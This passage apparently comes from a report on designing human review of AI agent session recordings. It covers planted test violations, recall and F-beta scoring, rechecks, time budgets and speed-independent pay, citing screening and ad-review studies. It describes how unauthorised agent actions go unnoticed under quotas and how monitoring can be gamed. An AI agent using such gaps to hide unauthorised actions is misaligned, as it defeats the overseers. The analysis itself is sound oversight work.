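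Letting reviewers look beyond the software's selection can limit the damage. In the study of AI-generated ads, Perla and colleagues asked reviewers about the script even when the software had found nothing wrong with it. If they had asked only when the software found a problem, the question would have been missing from 60 of the 88 reviews in which people marked one. But reviewers who have only 20.9 seconds don't have time for extra questions.

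### Planted violations

The company could quickly find out that the quota was failing by planting sessions with known violations. If it hid 60 of them among the 10,000 recordings, adding only 0.6% to the queue, reviewers watching random segments would catch about two.

Many airports do something similar. As *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains, their software projects pre-recorded images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. This measures screeners' performance and gives them feedback they would otherwise rarely get. It also makes threats seem more common, which matters because people are more likely to miss rare targets.

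*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. Only 10% of the 250 real displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, and told students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms.

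In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O, and they improved most on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that the students paid more attention to shapes like that letter, rather than searching more of the display. Planting file deletions might therefore help reviewers notice deletions but not a ticked box that stores the company's card. The company would need to plant many kinds of violation, including kinds that no agent has committed yet.

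A study modelled on breast screening was less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested planted targets against having two people check every image, with equal workloads. The planted targets raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. People found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, so they may just have become more willing to report a target. The study was small, with 13 or 14 people doing the initial search in each experiment, and it found only weak evidence that people became better at telling targets from harmless shapes.

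The participants also slowed down. In the first experiment, they took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds without planted targets. Reviewers with 20.9 seconds per recording couldn't slow down like this without missing their quota, so the quota could cancel part of the benefit of planting targets.

Making violations seem more common to reviewers takes many more planted sessions than measuring recall does. To raise violations from 1% to 10% of the queue, the company would have to add 1,000 violating sessions to the 10,000. It could make some of them with little work by swapping the instructions of similar recordings, as in *AgentHorizon*, but someone would still have to check each one.

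The results also have to reach someone who can use them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that some airports had not reported their screeners' test results as required between 2009 and 2014. The gaps, caused by incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploads, limited what the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) could learn for its training. GAO confirms that TSA has since acted on the recommendation to collect complete results. A company reviewing agent sessions could avoid this problem by recording the results in its review software from the start.

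### Scoring reviewers by recall

Planted violations make it possible to score reviewers on recall, the share of those violations they catch, which would remove the reward for approving everything. But scoring on recall alone would reward flagging everything, since a reviewer who flags all 10,000 sessions has a recall of 100%.

A combined score can limit both. Yu used one of these, called F-beta, to train the software:

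F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a β of 2 gives recall more weight than precision. Applied to the invented queue, it produces a very different ranking from the accuracy score:

| Reviewer | Accuracy score | Recall | Precision | F with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 99% | 0% | Nothing flagged | 0 |
| Watches a random segment | 97% | 3% | 1.4% | 0.02 |
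| Flags everything | 1% | 100% | 1% | 0.05 |
| Watches the segment chosen by software | 98% | 56% | 22% | 0.43 |

Reviewers who choose random segments would still get a better score by flagging everything. The new score would improve their work only if they also had a practical way to find violations.

A search found no study of human reviewers scored by recall, but results from software suggest some of the drawbacks. Perla and colleagues' software was correct in 46% of its flags. They could have raised that to 71%, but the software would then have caught only 15 of 29 faulty scenes. They accepted the extra false alarms because each took a reviewer one click. Clearing a wrongly flagged agent session may take someone 15 minutes.

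An overall recall score can also hide failures on rare violations. When Yu put more weight on recall during training, the software found 72% of requests for comments, private messages and similar contact, up from 50%. But its recall for the rarest and most fraud-prone category, invitations to private groups, fell from 100% to 46%. That category had only 35 examples in the test, and people may respond to scores differently than software does. Still, the company should report recall separately for each kind of violation.

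### Checking approved sessions again

A second review under the same quota would recover very few of the violations that the first reviewer missed. The reviewers in the original estimate approve about 9,800 sessions. If colleagues watched a new random segment of each, they would find two or three more unauthorised actions and wrongly flag another 194 sessions. The company would have nearly doubled its reviewing and found five or six of the 100 unauthorised actions in total.

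If software selected the segments, the second reviewer could catch some of the 14 actions that the first saw but didn't recognise. At an 80% recognition rate, the second reviewer would catch 11 of them, bringing the total to 67, if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. The mistakes may not be independent, because Chen and Howe cite an earlier experiment in which people tended to miss the same targets as their partners. Becker and colleagues, however, describe the evidence on double checking as mixed.

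Reviewers of the AI-generated ads marked the same problems much less often. Perla and colleagues report that, in scenes several people had reviewed, 26 of the 29 product problems the software hadn't flagged were each marked by only one person. More reviewers might therefore find more problems, but some of these marks could have been mistakes. Either way, a second person watching the same segment can't see the 30 actions that the software left out.

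A small, thorough recheck would be more useful. Suppose experienced staff watched 500 randomly chosen approved sessions in full. About five would contain an unauthorised action, and staff who recognised 80% of them would find four. The company could then estimate that its reviewers had missed roughly 100 across the whole queue. Each session would take 15 minutes to watch at double speed, and the recheck would leave most of the missed actions undiscovered. But it could reveal kinds of violation that nobody had thought to include in planted sessions.

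### More time for difficult sessions

In the estimate, reviewers miss actions mainly because they have too little time per recording. With five minutes, about 14 times the London budget, they would see ten minutes of footage at double speed and find about 28 of the 100 actions. With 15 minutes, about 43 times the London budget, they could watch everything at that speed and find 80.

Chen and Howe cite a finding that forcing people to search longer didn't reduce their misses in a difficult task. In that kind of experiment, people can see the whole image from the start. A recording reveals its contents over time, so giving reviewers more time lets them see things they otherwise couldn't.

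The company could also spend the same total time on fewer recordings. At 20.9 seconds each, 10,000 reviews take as long as watching 232 recordings in full at double speed. A random sample of 232 would contain about two unauthorised actions, and reviewers would probably find both, compared with three found under the quota. They would wrongly flag about five sessions instead of 198. The company would know that the remaining recordings were unreviewed, whereas the quota would give it thousands of approvals based on 42 seconds of footage each.

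Reviewers could find more if the company chose the 232 sessions by risk, for example by picking those with payments, deletions or messages to outsiders. If unauthorised actions were five times as common in that group, reviewers would find about nine.

Deciding how much time each session deserves is harder. Naito proposes a score based on features that software can count without judging the content, such as the number of claims, pages and references in a patent application. For an agent session, these could include its length, step count and number of files changed. Naito also separates the time needed to work out what kind of material an item contains from the time needed to judge it and respond. Similarly, a reviewer of agent sessions has to understand the task before judging any step.

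Nobody has calibrated the proposed score against real reviewing times. Countable features could also mislead. A three-minute session with one ambiguous deletion may be harder to judge than an hour of routine copying, but a system based on length would give it a twentieth of the time. The company would have to let reviewers ask for more time without a penalty, which would make the cost of each shift less predictable.

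### Pay that doesn't depend on speed

Removing speed bonuses would give reviewers one less reason to rush. Reviewers who noticed something odd could open the agent's instructions or replay a step without losing money. But a search found no study, in moderation or in agent review, of how ending speed bonuses affects recall.

The effect would probably be limited, because people rush for other reasons too. The reviewer of AI-generated ads who sped up during the session had no quota to meet. Moderators also fear discipline and dismissal, so a flat salary with a strict hourly target would leave much of the pressure in place. If the budget stayed at 20.9 seconds, even a reviewer who wanted to be careful would see only 42 seconds of each recording.

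Flat pay gives the employer somewhat less control over output, and a few reviewers may do very little. The company could instead pay a bonus for catching planted violations, but reviewers would then have a reason to learn what planted sessions look like and give less attention to the rest. The company would have to keep changing the planted sessions and include harmless ones that look just as suspicious, so that recognizing a planted session wasn't enough to earn the bonus.
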